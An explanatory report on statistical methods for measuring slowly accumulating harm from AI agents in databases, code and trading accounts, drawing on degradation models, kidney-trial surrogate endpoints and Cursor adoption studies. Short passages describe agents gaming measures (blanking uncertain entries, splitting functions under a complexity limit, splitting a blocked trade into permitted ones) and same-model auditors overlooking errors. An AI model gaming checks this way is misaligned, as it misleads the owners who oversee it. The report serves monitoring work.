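An agent may improve the number its owner watches without reducing the harm. If the owner counts only wrong telephone numbers, an agent can lower the count by leaving uncertain ones blank, but the salesperson still can't reach the customer. In code, an agent could split a complicated function into pieces that each fall just below the erosion measure's limit of 10 but may be as hard to understand as the original.

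A measure can also fail even if the agent doesn't adapt to it. In the experiment with outdated instructions, the old test command ran no tests, but the system reported success because the agents had passed the command's output through another command. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with that instruction, the first check of the fix tested nothing, but a count of how often agents checked their work would have included all 19.

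Orlanski and colleagues kept their quality scores hidden from the agents. An owner can take the same precaution, and can choose which edits to audit only after the agent has made them. The owner should also occasionally compare the measure with what it is meant to represent. For a code-quality score, this means checking whether a standard change takes less work as the score improves.

### When the auditor makes the same mistakes

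Checking 200 edits a day takes a lot of staff time, so a company may want a language model to do the audit. If the auditor is the same model as the agent, or a similar one, it may accept the agent's mistakes because it would make the same ones.

Suppose 500 of the 100,000 records are wrong and the auditing model marks 300 of those as correct. In a random sample of 1,000, it would find about 2 errors instead of 5, so the owner would estimate a stock of 200 errors. A larger sample wouldn't help, because even an audit of the whole database would find only 200. The trend can also be wrong. If an update led the model to mark 400 of the 500 errors as correct, the reported stock would fall by half even though no records had been corrected.

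*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) describes a related case in which a developer wanted to put a program's scoring rules into one shared model. An AI assistant advised against this as over-engineering, so copies of the rules remained throughout the code, and every later change to the rules affected all of them. An assistant that treats such copies as good design is unlikely to report them as debt. This is a single case about advice, not an audit, so it can't show how often the problem occurs.

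People could reveal the problem by rechecking some of the records that the model accepted, but they would have to check about 1,000 to find three errors, because only 300 of the 99,800 accepted records are wrong. That is as much work as the original audit without the model. Evidence that doesn't depend on any model's judgement often takes less work to use. Examples are returned letters, telephone numbers that don't connect, and the bank statements that bookkeepers use for reconciliation. These sources catch only some kinds of error, but whatever caused the agent's errors doesn't affect them.

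## Which statistical models can replace the survival curve?

An audit shows how many records in one database are wrong on one day. An owner with audits from many databases may also want to know how fast each database is getting worse, when it will reach a limit set in a contract, or how much the errors have cost so far. Several statistical models can estimate these things and, unlike a survival curve, they use the measured amount of harm. Most come from engineering, where testers track the wear of tyres, lasers and coatings. They call the way one item's measurement changes over time its *degradation path*, and the rate of change its *slope*.

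### A slope for each system

A *general path model* treats each measurement as a point on a smooth path plus an error:

yᵢ(t) = Dᵢ(t) + error

For the customer databases, yᵢ(t) is the audit's estimate for database *i* on day *t*, and Dᵢ(t) is the actual number of wrong records. If nobody repairs any records, Dᵢ(t) = bᵢt, where the slope bᵢ is the number of new wrong records per day at that company. According to Clark and colleagues, Lu and Meeker were among the first to analyse repeated measurements in this way, in 1993. Earlier studies mostly extrapolated each path to an estimated failure date and then analysed those dates.

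The model lets slopes differ between companies but assumes they vary around a common average. Suppose the slopes of many similar companies average 5, with a standard deviation of 1. One company audits 1,000 random records on each of days 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250, and finds 60 wrong ones in total.

1. With a slope of b, an audit on day t finds bt/100 wrong records on average. The five days add up to 750, so the expected total is 7.5b.
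2. The company's own data therefore suggest a slope of 60/7.5 = 8, with a standard error of about 1.
3. This error is about as large as the spread between companies, so the company's own result and the general average get about equal weight. The estimate is about 6.5.

With 10,000 records per audit, the company's own result would have a weight of about 90%. This adjustment helps an owner of a hundred databases avoid spending time on the ones whose audits looked worst by chance.

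The model needs several systems and at least a few measurements of each. Sometimes measuring a system destroys it, as when engineers test an adhesive by pulling the bond apart. A full audit has a similar effect if staff correct every error they find, because later measurements can no longer follow the original path. With one measurement per system, the model can estimate only the average path, which may look smooth even if the errors in each database appeared all at once.

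Its main weakness is that someone has to choose the shape of the path. In the first section's example with 1% daily repair, the database has 197 wrong records on day 50. A straight line from zero through that point predicts about 980 on day 250, but the expected number is 459. Where faults breed, a straight line drawn the same way predicts about 1,620 instead of 5,591. Clark and colleagues advise choosing a shape that reflects the physical cause. For example, in one common model of metal fatigue, a crack grows faster the longer it is, and for certain parameter values its length grows exponentially, as the number of breeding faults does. For a database with repair, the matching shape is the curve from the first section, with a separate inflow and repair rate for each company.

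A model can combine days and edits into one measure of time. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (Lee and Whitmore, 2006) describes *running time*, which advances with whatever causes the wear. In a study of railway workers, it advanced at different rates in different jobs, depending on exposure to diesel exhaust. Suppose that 2 customer records a day go out of date on their own, and that the agent doesn't update them but adds 0.005 errors per edit. One edit then ages the database as much as 0.0025 days, so a day with 1,000 edits counts as 3.5 days. If the company doubles the number of edits, a day counts as 6, and the model's slope stays the same.

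### When chance adds up too

Suppose an agent is expected to add 5 wrong records a day to a database, but an exact count on day 100 finds 530 instead of 500. A path model predicts 1,250 for day 250 if it treats the extra 30 as a counting error, or 1,325 if it attributes them to a steeper slope of 5.3 a day. But the agent may have made the extra errors over a few days and then returned to its usual rate. In that case the errors remain in the database, and the right prediction is 530 + 150 × 5 = 1,280.

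*Stochastic process models* describe this third possibility. They treat the growth in each period as partly random, and the random part stays in the total. The most common one is the Wiener process with drift:

X(t) = μt + σW(t)

In a Wiener process with drift, the change over any period of length Δt follows a normal distribution with mean μΔt and variance σ²Δt. The process can fall as well as rise, so it suits an investment account that may drift towards either shares or bonds. If each trade moves the account by 0.5 percentage points and 60% of trades favour shares, the drift is 0.1 points per trade towards shares, and the variance per trade is 0.24.

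| Trades | Expected drift towards shares | Typical deviation by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 point | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 4.9 points |
| 1,000 | 100 points | 15.5 points |

The last row is impossible in a real account, which would run out of bonds to sell. The drift reaches twice the noise after about a hundred trades.

For harm that can only grow, engineers often use a *gamma process*, in which every change is positive. As King, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability Analysis of Polymeric Materials*, explain, the growth x in a period follows a gamma distribution. If the average grows steadily, its density is

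f(x) = x^(ηΔt − 1) e^(−x/ξ) / [Γ(ηΔt) ξ^(ηΔt)]

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. The mean growth is ηξΔt and the variance is ηξ²Δt. With η = 5 per day and ξ = 1, both are 5 a day, as in the database without repair. A Wiener process with the same mean and variance would let the stock fall on about one day in 80, although nobody had corrected anything.

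Lee and Whitmore mention a variant that suits a stock of errors that levels off because people repair them. It is the *Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process*, in which the value keeps being pulled back towards an equilibrium. In the database with 1% daily repair, the number of unrepaired errors would typically be within about 22 of its plateau of 500.

Process models need nearly exact measurements. On day 100, the real stock of wrong records typically differs from 500 by about 22, but an estimate from an audit of 1,000 records is typically off by about 220. A plain process model would treat most of this sampling error as real change. If one audit suggested 700 wrong records and the next 400, a gamma process couldn't fit the data, because a gamma process never decreases. Extended versions allow for measurement error, but Clark and colleagues recommend general path models in most cases, partly because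 process models handle curved trends poorly. They acknowledge that path models can give confidence bands that are too narrow when the errors are large. A process model is a reasonable choice for an agent's brokerage account, where every position is on record, but a path model is usually better for a database that people check by sampling.

### When will the harm reach a limit?

Some thresholds are real, such as the number of errors at which a contract imposes a penalty. For these, a *first-passage model* derives the crossing date from how the harm builds up over time, so the analyst doesn't have to wait for crossings and count them.

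Suppose the limit for the database without repair is 1,000 wrong records. The drift is 5 wrong records a day. The variance also grows by 5 a day, because counts of independent rare errors have a variance equal to their mean.

1. The expected crossing date is 1,000/5 = day 200.
2. By day 200, the accumulated variance is 200 × 5 = 1,000, so the stock typically differs from its expected value by √1,000 ≈ 32 records.
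3. At 5 records a day, 32 records correspond to about 6.3 days, which is the standard deviation of the crossing date.

For a Wiener process with drift μ and a limit x, the crossing time follows the *inverse Gaussian distribution*, with density

f(t) = x / √(2πσ²t³) × exp[−(x − μt)² / (2σ²t)]

The crossing time has mean x/μ and variance xσ²/μ³. Here the variance is 5,000/125 = 40 days squared, which agrees with step 3. About 95% of crossings would fall between days 188 and 213.

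The same path gives a date for any other limit, and each new measurement improves the forecast. If an exact count finds 560 wrong records on day 100, the limit is 440 records away, so the expected crossing date moves earlier, to day 188, and its standard deviation shrinks to about 4 days. A survival analysis would record this company only as "not yet crossed on day 100".

The 6.3 days cover only the random variation for one agent whose error rate is known. Another company's agent would be expected to cross on day 250 if it made 4 errors a day, or on day 167 if it made 6. An analyst who doesn't know the error rate therefore faces much more uncertainty than the formula includes, and has to add the uncertainty from the path model.

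First-passage models can also handle databases that may never cross. Suppose a company has 990 wrong records, its agent adds 5 a day, and staff correct 6 a day on average. The net drift is 1 record a day away from the limit, and the variance is 5 + 6 = 11. According to the formula Lee and Whitmore give, the probability of ever crossing is

exp(−2 × distance × drift / variance) = exp(−2 × 10 × 1 / 11) ≈ 16%

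In *threshold regression*, the drift and the starting distance from the limit may each depend on features of the system, such as the model that runs the agent or whether a safeguard is in place. This separates the effect of an agent that makes few errors from the effect of a database that started out clean, whereas a hazard ratio would combine the two. But crossing dates alone may not be enough to separate them. An agent that starts 1,000 errors from the limit and makes 5 a day has an expected crossing on day 200, and so does one that starts 500 errors away and makes 2.5 a day. Only the spread of the dates would differ, at about 6 days for the first and 9 for the second, and Lee and Whitmore warn that small samples or censoring can hide such details. Measuring how the errors accumulate before the crossing solves this problem.

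A harder objection is that the measured path may not be the degradation itself. Singpurwalla (2006), in *On competing risk and degradation processes*, criticised the usual practice of treating a visible quantity, such as crack length, as the degradation and saying that the item fails at some unspecified threshold. He separated the hidden process that causes the failure from a visible *marker* that moves with it, and treated the threshold as unknown too. This distinction fits code better than databases. A complexity score is a marker that may be only loosely connected to what the owner cares about, which is how hard the code is to change. If nobody knows how many wrong records the sales staff will tolerate before they stop using the database, the forecast should also average over several possible thresholds. If 500, 1,000 and 1,500 wrong records are equally likely thresholds, the expected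 dates range from day 100 to day 300, so the 6-day standard deviation hardly matters.

### When owners retire the worst systems

Like survival curves, path models can mislead when people stop using the worst systems. Suppose 100 companies have one agent each, and half of the agents make 8 errors a day while the other half make 2. Before the first audit, the companies switch off 40 of the worse agents, because staff complain, and 5 of the better ones. The 55 remaining agents average 3.1 errors a day, compared with 5 for the original 100 and 7.3 for the 45 that the companies switched off.

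A *joint model* analyses the path and the retirement together. In a simple version, both depend on the same slope:

yᵢ(t) = bᵢt + error

hᵢ(t) = h₀(t) × exp(αbᵢ)

Here hᵢ(t) is the hazard of retirement for agent *i*, and h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that all agents share. If α is zero, retirement does not depend on the slope, and the path model alone is enough. If α is positive, an early retirement is evidence of a steep slope, and the joint model raises its estimate of that agent's slope.

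The ordinary path model also works if the owners' decisions depended only on audits that are in the data. If every company had carried out several good audits before the first agent was switched off, the steep slopes would be on record. The joint model is necessary when owners act on something else, such as complaints, but the data provide little evidence of whether its assumed link is right. In the example, nobody audited the 45 retired agents' databases, so the analyst would have to estimate α from other companies or guess it, and should report how the result changes with the guess. It is much easier to audit every database on the day its agent is switched off.

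Audit timing can mislead in the same way. If a company audits only after a run of complaints, its measurements will tend to come from bad periods. An analyst can add the audit dates to the joint model as another kind of event, but auditing on a fixed schedule avoids the problem. The company can still run extra audits after complaints if it labels them.

### Adding up the cost per system

Sometimes the only reliable data are bills. A company may not know how many of its records are wrong, but it knows when it paid someone to clean them up. The *mean cumulative function*, which the statistician Wayne Nelson developed for repeated repairs of products, gives the average cost per system up to any date:

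M(t) = Σ (costs on day tⱼ) / (systems under observation on day tⱼ), over all days tⱼ up to t

Suppose three companies enter the study on the same day. A and B stay for 250 days, and C leaves on day 150.

| Day | Payment | Companies observed | Increase in the mean | Mean cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A pays $300 | 3 | $100 | $100 |
| 100 | C pays $150 | 3 | $50 | $150 |
| 120 | B pays $450 | 3 | $150 | $300 |
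| 200 | A pays $500 | 2 | $250 | $550 |

Dividing the $1,400 total by three companies would give an average of only $467, because it counts C, which left before it could have a late bill. A survival analysis of the time to the first payment would leave out A's $500 bill, the largest.

The method needs no assumption about the shape of the path, but it doesn't forecast, and it requires that companies leave for reasons unrelated to their costs. Its more serious weakness for slow harm is that a company that never cleans up has no bills, so neglect looks cheap. The analyst can avoid this by charging for the burden instead of the clean-ups. At one cent per wrong-record-day, the database with 5 errors a day and 1% daily repair would cost about $791 in 250 days, whether or not anyone noticed the errors.

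### Kidney disease: a slope instead of an event

The best-tested example of replacing an event with a slope comes from medicine. Chronic kidney disease gradually lowers the *glomerular filtration rate* (GFR), which measures how much blood the kidneys filter, in millilitres per minute adjusted for body size. Kidney failure often comes ten years or more after the disease begins. A patient whose GFR starts at 60 and falls by 3.5 a year would take about 13 years to reach 15, a level that trials count as a serious outcome.

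Kidney disease trials traditionally waited for kidney failure or for a doubling of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys get worse. They therefore had to be large and long, or to recruit patients who were already very ill. *eGFR slope as a primary endpoint for clinical trials of CKD progression* (Odler and Fu, 2024) points out that the results then depend on the few patients who decline fast enough to reach the endpoint during the trial. *Effects of Empagliflozin on Progression of Chronic Kidney Disease*, an analysis of a large drug trial, notes that most people whose kidneys eventually fail come from the moderate-risk group, because that group is so much larger. A study that tracked when databases crossed a threshold would be biased in the same way towards the worst agents.

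Researchers proposed comparing the slope of GFR in treated and untreated patients instead. The slope is then a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. It isn't enough that patients with steeper slopes suffer kidney failure sooner. A drug might improve the slope without preventing kidney failure, just as an agent might reduce the number of wrong telephone numbers by deleting them. The strongest test compares whole trials:

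1. For each trial, estimate how much the treatment changed the slope.
2. For the same trial, estimate how much it changed the hazard of the clinical outcome.
3. Across all trials, check how well the first effect predicts the second.

*GFR Slope as a Surrogate End Point for Kidney Disease Progression* (Inker, Heerspink and colleagues, 2019) tested GFR slope as a surrogate end point using individual patients' records. *A meta-analysis of GFR slope as a surrogate endpoint for kidney failure* (Inker, Collier and colleagues, 2023) was a larger analysis. Both estimated the slopes with a form of joint model to account for patients leaving a trial because their kidneys are failing. The *total slope* runs from the start of treatment, and the *chronic slope* leaves out the first three months. R² is the share of the variation in clinical effects between trials that the effects on the slope account for.

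| | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment comparisons | 47 | 66 |
| Patients | 60,620 | 186,312 |
| Types of treatment | 12 | 17 |
| Patients who reached the clinical endpoint | 7,115 | 11,396 |
| R² for the total slope over 3 years (95% interval) | 0.97 (0.78 to 1.00) | 0.97 (0.82 to 1.00) |
| R² for the chronic slope (95% interval) | 0.96 (0.63 to 1.00) | 0.55 (0.25 to 0.77) |

In the 2023 analysis, a treatment that slowed the yearly loss of GFR by 0.75 lowered the hazard of the clinical endpoint by about 23% on average. Treatments with no effect on the three-year total slope had little or no effect on the endpoint. Both results matter because a surrogate should predict when a treatment will fail as well as when it will work.

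In 2019, Inker and colleagues reported that regulators had not approved the GFR slope because they doubted that such small differences in GFR would really benefit patients. In their *Request for Qualification Opinion* (2022), CKD-EPI and the National Kidney Foundation asked the European Medicines Agency to accept the slope as a basis for ordinary drug approvals. The agency has since done so, according to Tufts Medicine, where the lead researcher works. The US Food and Drug Administration has also accepted it, though agencies that decide whether to pay for drugs have generally been more sceptical of surrogates. Drug companies benefit from shorter trials, and many of the researchers had consulted for them, so it is reassuring that the case rests on data from many separate trials.

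### Where the kidney slope can mislead

Many kidney drugs change GFR as soon as patients start taking them, and the later effect can go in the opposite direction. GFR then doesn't follow a straight line, and the apparent benefit depends on the length of the trial. For example, a drug might lower GFR by 2 at once, then reduce the yearly loss from 3.5 to 2.5.

| Length of trial | GFR lost without the drug | GFR lost with the drug | Benefit per year (total slope) |
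|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.5 | 4.5 | −1.0 |
| 2 years | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| 3 years | 10.5 | 9.5 | 0.33 |
| 10 years | 35.0 | 27.0 | 0.80 |

The chronic slope would show a benefit of 1.0 from the beginning. That is the better answer if the first drop is a harmless effect that disappears when the patient stops the drug, but not if it is lasting damage. A safeguard for an agent can create the same difficulty. If installing it introduces 100 errors into the database and it then halves the rate of new errors from 5 to 2.5 a day, the database will contain more errors than an unprotected one until day 40.

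In the 2019 results, both slopes predicted the clinical effect almost perfectly, so the choice between them seemed to make little difference. After the researchers added 19 trials, many of which tested new types of drug, the R² of the chronic slope fell from 0.96 to 0.55. For a large future trial with a benefit of 0.75 on the chronic slope, the predicted hazard ratio ranged from 0.51 to 1.18, so the drug might do harm. The same benefit on the total slope gave a range of 0.60 to 0.89. A surrogate for agents could have the same problem, because a measure that works for one set of treatments can fail for treatments that work differently.

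Even the result for the total slope may be somewhat inflated. Laboratories estimate GFR from creatinine, and a doubling of creatinine is part of the clinical endpoint, so a drug's immediate effect on creatinine can influence both the slope and the endpoint. When Inker and colleagues used a stricter endpoint without the doubling, the R² of the total slope was 0.92, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.99. A drug that changes a patient's muscle mass or diet can also change creatinine without affecting the kidneys, so the researchers advise caution with such drugs and with any treatment unlike those in the trials.

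Using the slope made trials shorter, but a few months of data would still be too little. In the 2019 analysis, a large trial needed a benefit of 0.48 on the three-year total slope, or 1.32 on the one-year slope, to make a clinical benefit at least 97.5% probable.

### What agent research lacks

For a database, the slope may not need this kind of validation. A wrong telephone number is already a small harm, so an owner who counts wrong records is measuring the harm itself. The count does need validation if the owner uses it to predict something else, such as how many customers the company will fail to reach in a product recall. Indirect measures, such as erosion and verbosity in code, always need validation.

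None of the studies in the earlier sections shows whether a safeguard's effect on the slope predicts its effect on the final harm. Showing that would require many trials that compare systems with and without a safeguard and measure both the slope and the final harm. Orlanski and colleagues' test of different prompts comes closest. The anti-slop prompt lowered erosion for all three GPT models, but none of them solved more checkpoints with it. This resembles a kidney trial in which the surrogate improves but patients don't benefit, except that the solve rate isn't the final harm. The benchmark didn't follow the programs through years of maintenance.

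A handful of trials would not be enough to show whether a slope can replace events. In 2019, the kidney researchers had nine studies of diseases that attack the kidney's filters. The R² for the total slope was 0.99, but its interval ran from 0.33 to 1.00, so the slope could have been an almost perfect substitute or quite a poor one. Narrowing that interval took dozens of trials, which existed only because doctors had spent decades waiting for the events that the slope was meant to replace.

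### Which model fits which data

| Data or situation | Suitable model | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Several audits of each of many systems | General path model with a slope for each system | The chosen shape may be wrong beyond the last audit |
| Only one measurement of each system | Path model for the average only | Sudden steps in single systems stay hidden |
| Nearly exact readings of something that can rise and fall, such as an account's share of stocks | Wiener process with drift | Measurement errors look like real changes |
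| Nearly exact readings of harm that only grows | Gamma process | It can't fit any fall, even one caused by a counting error |
| Steady repair that leads to a plateau | Path model with a repair rate, or an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process | Early data say little about the plateau |
| A limit that has real consequences | First-passage model or threshold regression | The forecast is too confident if the slope is uncertain |
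| Systems that people audit or retire because they look bad | Joint model of path and event | The data can't fully test the assumed link |
| Dated costs that recur | Mean cumulative function | Neglected systems look cheap |
| A score that only stands in for the final harm | Any of these for the score, plus trials that measure both | The score may improve while the harm doesn't |

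## How can one tell whether an agent or a safeguard changed the rate of harm?

A rising stock of harm does not prove that the agent caused it, because code, records and accounts also get worse when only people work on them. The owner needs a baseline to judge the agent.

### Four possible baselines

Suppose a company's database contains 300 wrong records when the company installs an agent, and 700 a hundred days later. The simplest baseline, the number before the agent arrived, gives an increase of 400, but this includes records that would have gone out of date anyway.

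A human team doing the same work is a better baseline. If wrong records at a similar company without an agent rose from 200 to 450 in the same hundred days, subtracting that increase of 250 from the increase of 400 at the company with the agent leaves 150 to attribute to the agent. However, the two companies may differ in other ways.

The owner can also save a copy of the database on the first day, leave it untouched, and check samples of both versions on day 100. The copy shows how many records go out of date when nobody maintains them. This comparison makes the agent look better than a comparison with a human team would, because the team would have updated at least some records. An untouched copy is a better baseline for code, which doesn't become more tangled unless someone edits it.

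The natural baseline for an updated safeguard is its previous version. The owner can keep the old version running in the background, recording the edits it would have blocked without blocking them. This shows how the two versions' decisions differ, but not how errors build up afterwards. The owner should also keep comparing new versions with the original, because if each of five updates lets through 10% more errors than the version before it, the fifth lets through 61% more than the original.

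### Comparing two changes

The calculation with the second company is an example of *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group with the agent:

Effect = (700 − 300) − (450 − 200) = 150 wrong records

The second company started with fewer wrong records, but this doesn't affect the result because the comparison uses only the changes. Anything that adds the same number of errors at both companies, such as a new postcode system, also cancels out.

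The method relies on the *parallel-trends assumption*, which here means that the first company would also have gained 250 wrong records if it had not installed the agent. Nobody can observe this, but audits from before the installation can make it more or less plausible. The assumption looks reasonable if both databases had been gaining 2.5 wrong records a day. If the first had already been gaining 4 a day, that earlier trend would account for its whole increase of 400.

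### What happened after projects adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) applied difference-in-differences to 806 open-source GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor that can change many files on its own, between January 2024 and March 2025. Each project had at least 10 stars and a Cursor configuration file, and the researchers used the date of the first such file as the adoption date.

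For comparison, the researchers selected 1,380 projects that never visibly adopted Cursor. They estimated each project's probability of adopting Cursor from its age and its activity in each of the previous six months. They matched each adopter with up to three projects that had a similar probability and the same main programming language. The main analysis included 801 adopters and 1,172 comparison projects, with monthly data up to August 2025.

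Because the adoption dates differed, late adopters could also serve as comparisons for early ones until they adopted Cursor. The researchers fitted a statistical model only to months without Cursor, used it to predict what each adopter's figures would have been without Cursor, and averaged the differences between the actual and predicted figures.

| Outcome | Average change after adoption | Statistically significant? |
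|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | No |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | Yes |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | Yes |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |

Static-analysis warnings are possible faults that a program finds by reading the code without running it. The complexity measure adds up how hard each part of the code is to follow.

The gain in speed from Cursor lasted only two months. Commits rose by 55.4% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, then returned to about their usual level, and lines added followed a similar pattern. Warnings and complexity stayed high throughout the six months tracked after adoption. A team that evaluated Cursor after one month would have seen most of the gain in speed but little of the lasting rise in warnings and complexity.

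Warnings and complexity are measured as totals, so they rise as a program grows. When He and colleagues ran a further analysis that held code size constant, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. Much of the increase therefore seems to come from writing more code. The owner still has to deal with the larger totals, but a human team that wrote code equally fast might have produced almost as many warnings.

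The same analysis found that complexity slows later work. Its coefficient implies that doubling the complexity reduces the lines added in the next month by about 39%, although the paper's text gives 64.5%. Using the lower figure, a 41.6% rise in complexity would reduce output by about 22%, too little to explain the loss of such a large initial gain. He et al. suspect that many developers also became frustrated with Cursor and used it less.

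### How far to trust the Cursor result

The finding about quality depends on the statistical method. In an appendix, He and colleagues repeated the analysis with a method that first estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters. The gain in lines added remained, but warnings fell by 10.5% and complexity by 3.8%, and neither change was statistically significant. The researchers note that this method is less precise because many of the monthly groups contained fewer than 100 projects. But imprecision alone is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because the method's 95% interval for complexity, about −23% to +20%, excludes the main result of 41.6%. The main method also adjusts for each project's size and activity in every month, while the other adjusts only for their values before adoption. He and colleagues couldn't determine which method was right and advise caution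 about the quality results.

The parallel-trends assumption is plausible here because, after the model adjusted for other differences, adopters and comparison projects had developed similarly before adoption. It could still fail if, for example, teams adopted Cursor just as they began a large extension that would have made their code more complex anyway.

A configuration file also shows that someone set up Cursor, but not how much the team used it. The comparison projects may have used other AI tools without leaving a trace. The study therefore compares projects that visibly adopted Cursor with ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025, when many programmers already used AI.

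Cursor introduced its agent mode in November 2024 and made it the default in February 2025, and the data end in August 2025. Current agents are much more capable, so the size of the effect may be very different now.

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, used the same design to study agents that work more autonomously, with data up to November 2025. In 401 projects with no earlier sign of an AI code editor, lines added rose by 76.6% and complexity by 34.9%. In 117 projects that already used one, lines added didn't change significantly, but complexity rose by 42.9%. But complexity in the second group was already significantly elevated two months before the first agent contribution, so something other than the agents may have started the increase.

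### How Google measured an effect too small to see in one action

Assigning systems to groups at random avoids the need to assume parallel trends, but an immediate effect can still hide a slow one. Google had this problem with the advertisements on its search page. Showing more of them may immediately bring more clicks, while users gradually learn to ignore advertisements. No single advertisement changes this habit enough to measure.

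Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how Google separated the two effects:

1. Two random groups of users see the same page, which confirms that they behave alike.
2. One group sees a changed page, typically for about three months, while the other keeps the usual one.
3. Both groups see the same page again. The immediate effect has now gone, so any remaining difference in clicking comes from what users learned.

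This gives a result only at the end. To track the learning as it happened, Google also showed the changed page to a new random set of users each day, for that day only. These users saw the same page as the long-term group, but only the long-term group was used to it, so the difference between the two groups measured what users had learned so far.

Hohnhold and colleagues show results for ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. Users' willingness to click changed more and more slowly as it approached a new level, much like the number of wrong records under steady repair. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, attribute the shifts to the relevance of the advertisements and the quality of the pages they linked to. In 2011, Google changed its advertising auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of advertisements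 on its mobile search page by about half over two years.

Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, point out that Google's method needs many users and changes to the software that runs the experiments. They propose measuring how the gap between two ordinary groups changes over time. This is easier and detects smaller effects, but a seasonal change in the gap can look like learning. In one experiment at Microsoft, a new button on a news page got 28% more clicks than the old one, but the difference shrank every day. The researchers think users had clicked because they were confused, and Microsoft stopped the experiment early.

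Long experiments also lose participants. In *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) warn that the users who remain may differ from those who left, which can create an apparent trend.

A company could use Google's design to test whether old errors cause new ones. Suppose each database in one group has an agent that makes 5 errors a day, and each database in another group has an agent that makes 1. After 100 days, both groups use the better agent. If errors don't spread, every database then gains 1 new error a day. If each wrong record causes 0.02 others a day and people repair 1% of wrong records a day, each database in the first group has about 859 wrong records at the switch and then gains about 18 new ones a day. Each database in the second group has about 172 and gains about 4 a day. Since the agents are now the same, the accumulated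 errors must account for the difference.

### Why the number of blocked actions says little

The number of actions a safeguard blocked doesn't show whether it reduced harm that builds up slowly. Suppose the database agent also tries to delete two customer records by mistake every day, and a per-action check stops it each time. After 250 days, the check has blocked 500 deletions. It was worth having, but it let all the small errors through, so the expected number of wrong records is still 459.

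A change in the number of blocked actions is equally hard to interpret. If it drops from 500 to 50, the agent may have improved, someone may have loosened the check, or the agent may have found a way around it. In an investment account that allows each trade to move the share of stocks by at most 0.5 percentage points, an agent could split a blocked 2-point trade into four permitted ones. The log would show one blocked trade, even though the share of stocks had moved by the full 2 points.

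### Limits on totals

An *error budget* is the maximum number of errors allowed in a period. Companies that run online services use such budgets for downtime. A target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days, and a team that has used up those minutes may postpone new features. If the owner of the customer database allows 200 new errors in 250 days, the agent uses up the budget by about day 40. Staff who audit 200 of the 1,000 daily edits find only about a fifth of the errors, so they would stop the agent after finding 40. The true total would then typically be between about 172 and 228.

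A *cumulative loss limit* does the same for money. One of the trading agents that Naja and colleagues studied lost an average of 0.043% per trade over 1,507 trades. If the losses had come evenly, a limit of 10 percentage points on their sum would have stopped the agent after about 230 trades. But if the return on a single trade typically varies by 1 point, an agent that breaks even on average would typically be about 15 points up or down after 230 trades. The limit therefore caps the loss but can't show whether the agent was bad or unlucky.

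*Scheduled repair* leaves the agent running and removes errors on fixed dates. If staff corrected every wrong record every 50 days, the expected stock would never exceed 197. But finding every wrong record means checking all 100,000. If staff found only half each time, the stock would eventually cycle between about 141 and 282.

The table compares these safeguards over 250 days, with 5 errors a day before any safeguard and 1% daily repair.

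| Safeguard | Edits completed | New errors | Wrong records on day 250 | Burden in wrong-record-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that stops only large errors | 250,000 | 1,250 | 459 | 79,100 |
| Safeguard that halves small errors | 250,000 | 625 | 229 | 39,600 |
| Error budget of 200 | 40,000 | 200 | 20 | 18,000 |
| Complete repair every 50 days | 250,000 | 1,250 | 197, just before repair | 26,600 |

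The error budget gives the lowest burden mainly because the agent stops working for 210 days. A comparison of safeguards should therefore include how much work the agent finished. Scheduled repair lets the agent do all its work but requires staff to check it.

### A change in level or a change in slope

A clean-up reduces the accumulated harm once, while a safeguard that prevents errors slows its growth. Suppose two databases each gain 5 errors a day and nobody routinely repairs them. On day 100, staff correct 200 records in one database, and the other gets a safeguard that reduces new errors to 4 a day.

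| Day | Wrong records after the clean-up | Wrong records with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 900 |
| 300 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 400 | 1,800 | 1,700 |

A single audit on day 200 would favour the clean-up. With several audits before and after day 100, the owner can estimate both kinds of change:

N(t) = a + bt + cS + d(t − 100)S

Here S is 0 before day 100 and 1 afterwards, *c* is the change in level, and *d* is the change in slope. The clean-up has *c* = −200 and *d* = 0, and the safeguard has *c* = 0 and *d* = −1.

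Routine repair makes it harder to tell a clean-up from a safeguard. If people correct 1% of wrong records a day, the clean-up's benefit shrinks from 200 records to 74 after another 100 days. The safeguard's benefit grows until it levels off at 100 records, so it eventually looks like a change in level. Counting new errors avoids the confusion, because the safeguard lowers them from 5 to 4 a day and the clean-up doesn't affect them.

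Written instructions for coding agents may change how quickly harm builds up, though in SlopCodeBench better prompts mostly lowered its level. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined working projects using the data from Agarwal and colleagues' study. Among projects without an earlier AI editor, complexity rose by 26.7% in those that stored instructions or settings for AI tools with their code, and by 52.7% in those that didn't. The gap widened in the months after adoption.

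This is weak evidence that the instructions work. Projects with instructions were more popular and may have had more careful teams, and some may have added the instructions only after adopting agents. The difference between the two estimates could also be due to chance, since it is only about 1.3 times its standard error if the estimates are independent.

### How many records and how many databases?

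Suppose an owner wants to know whether a safeguard lowers the share of wrong records from 0.5% to 0.25%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.005 and p₂ = 0.0025, this gives about 9,400 records per group.

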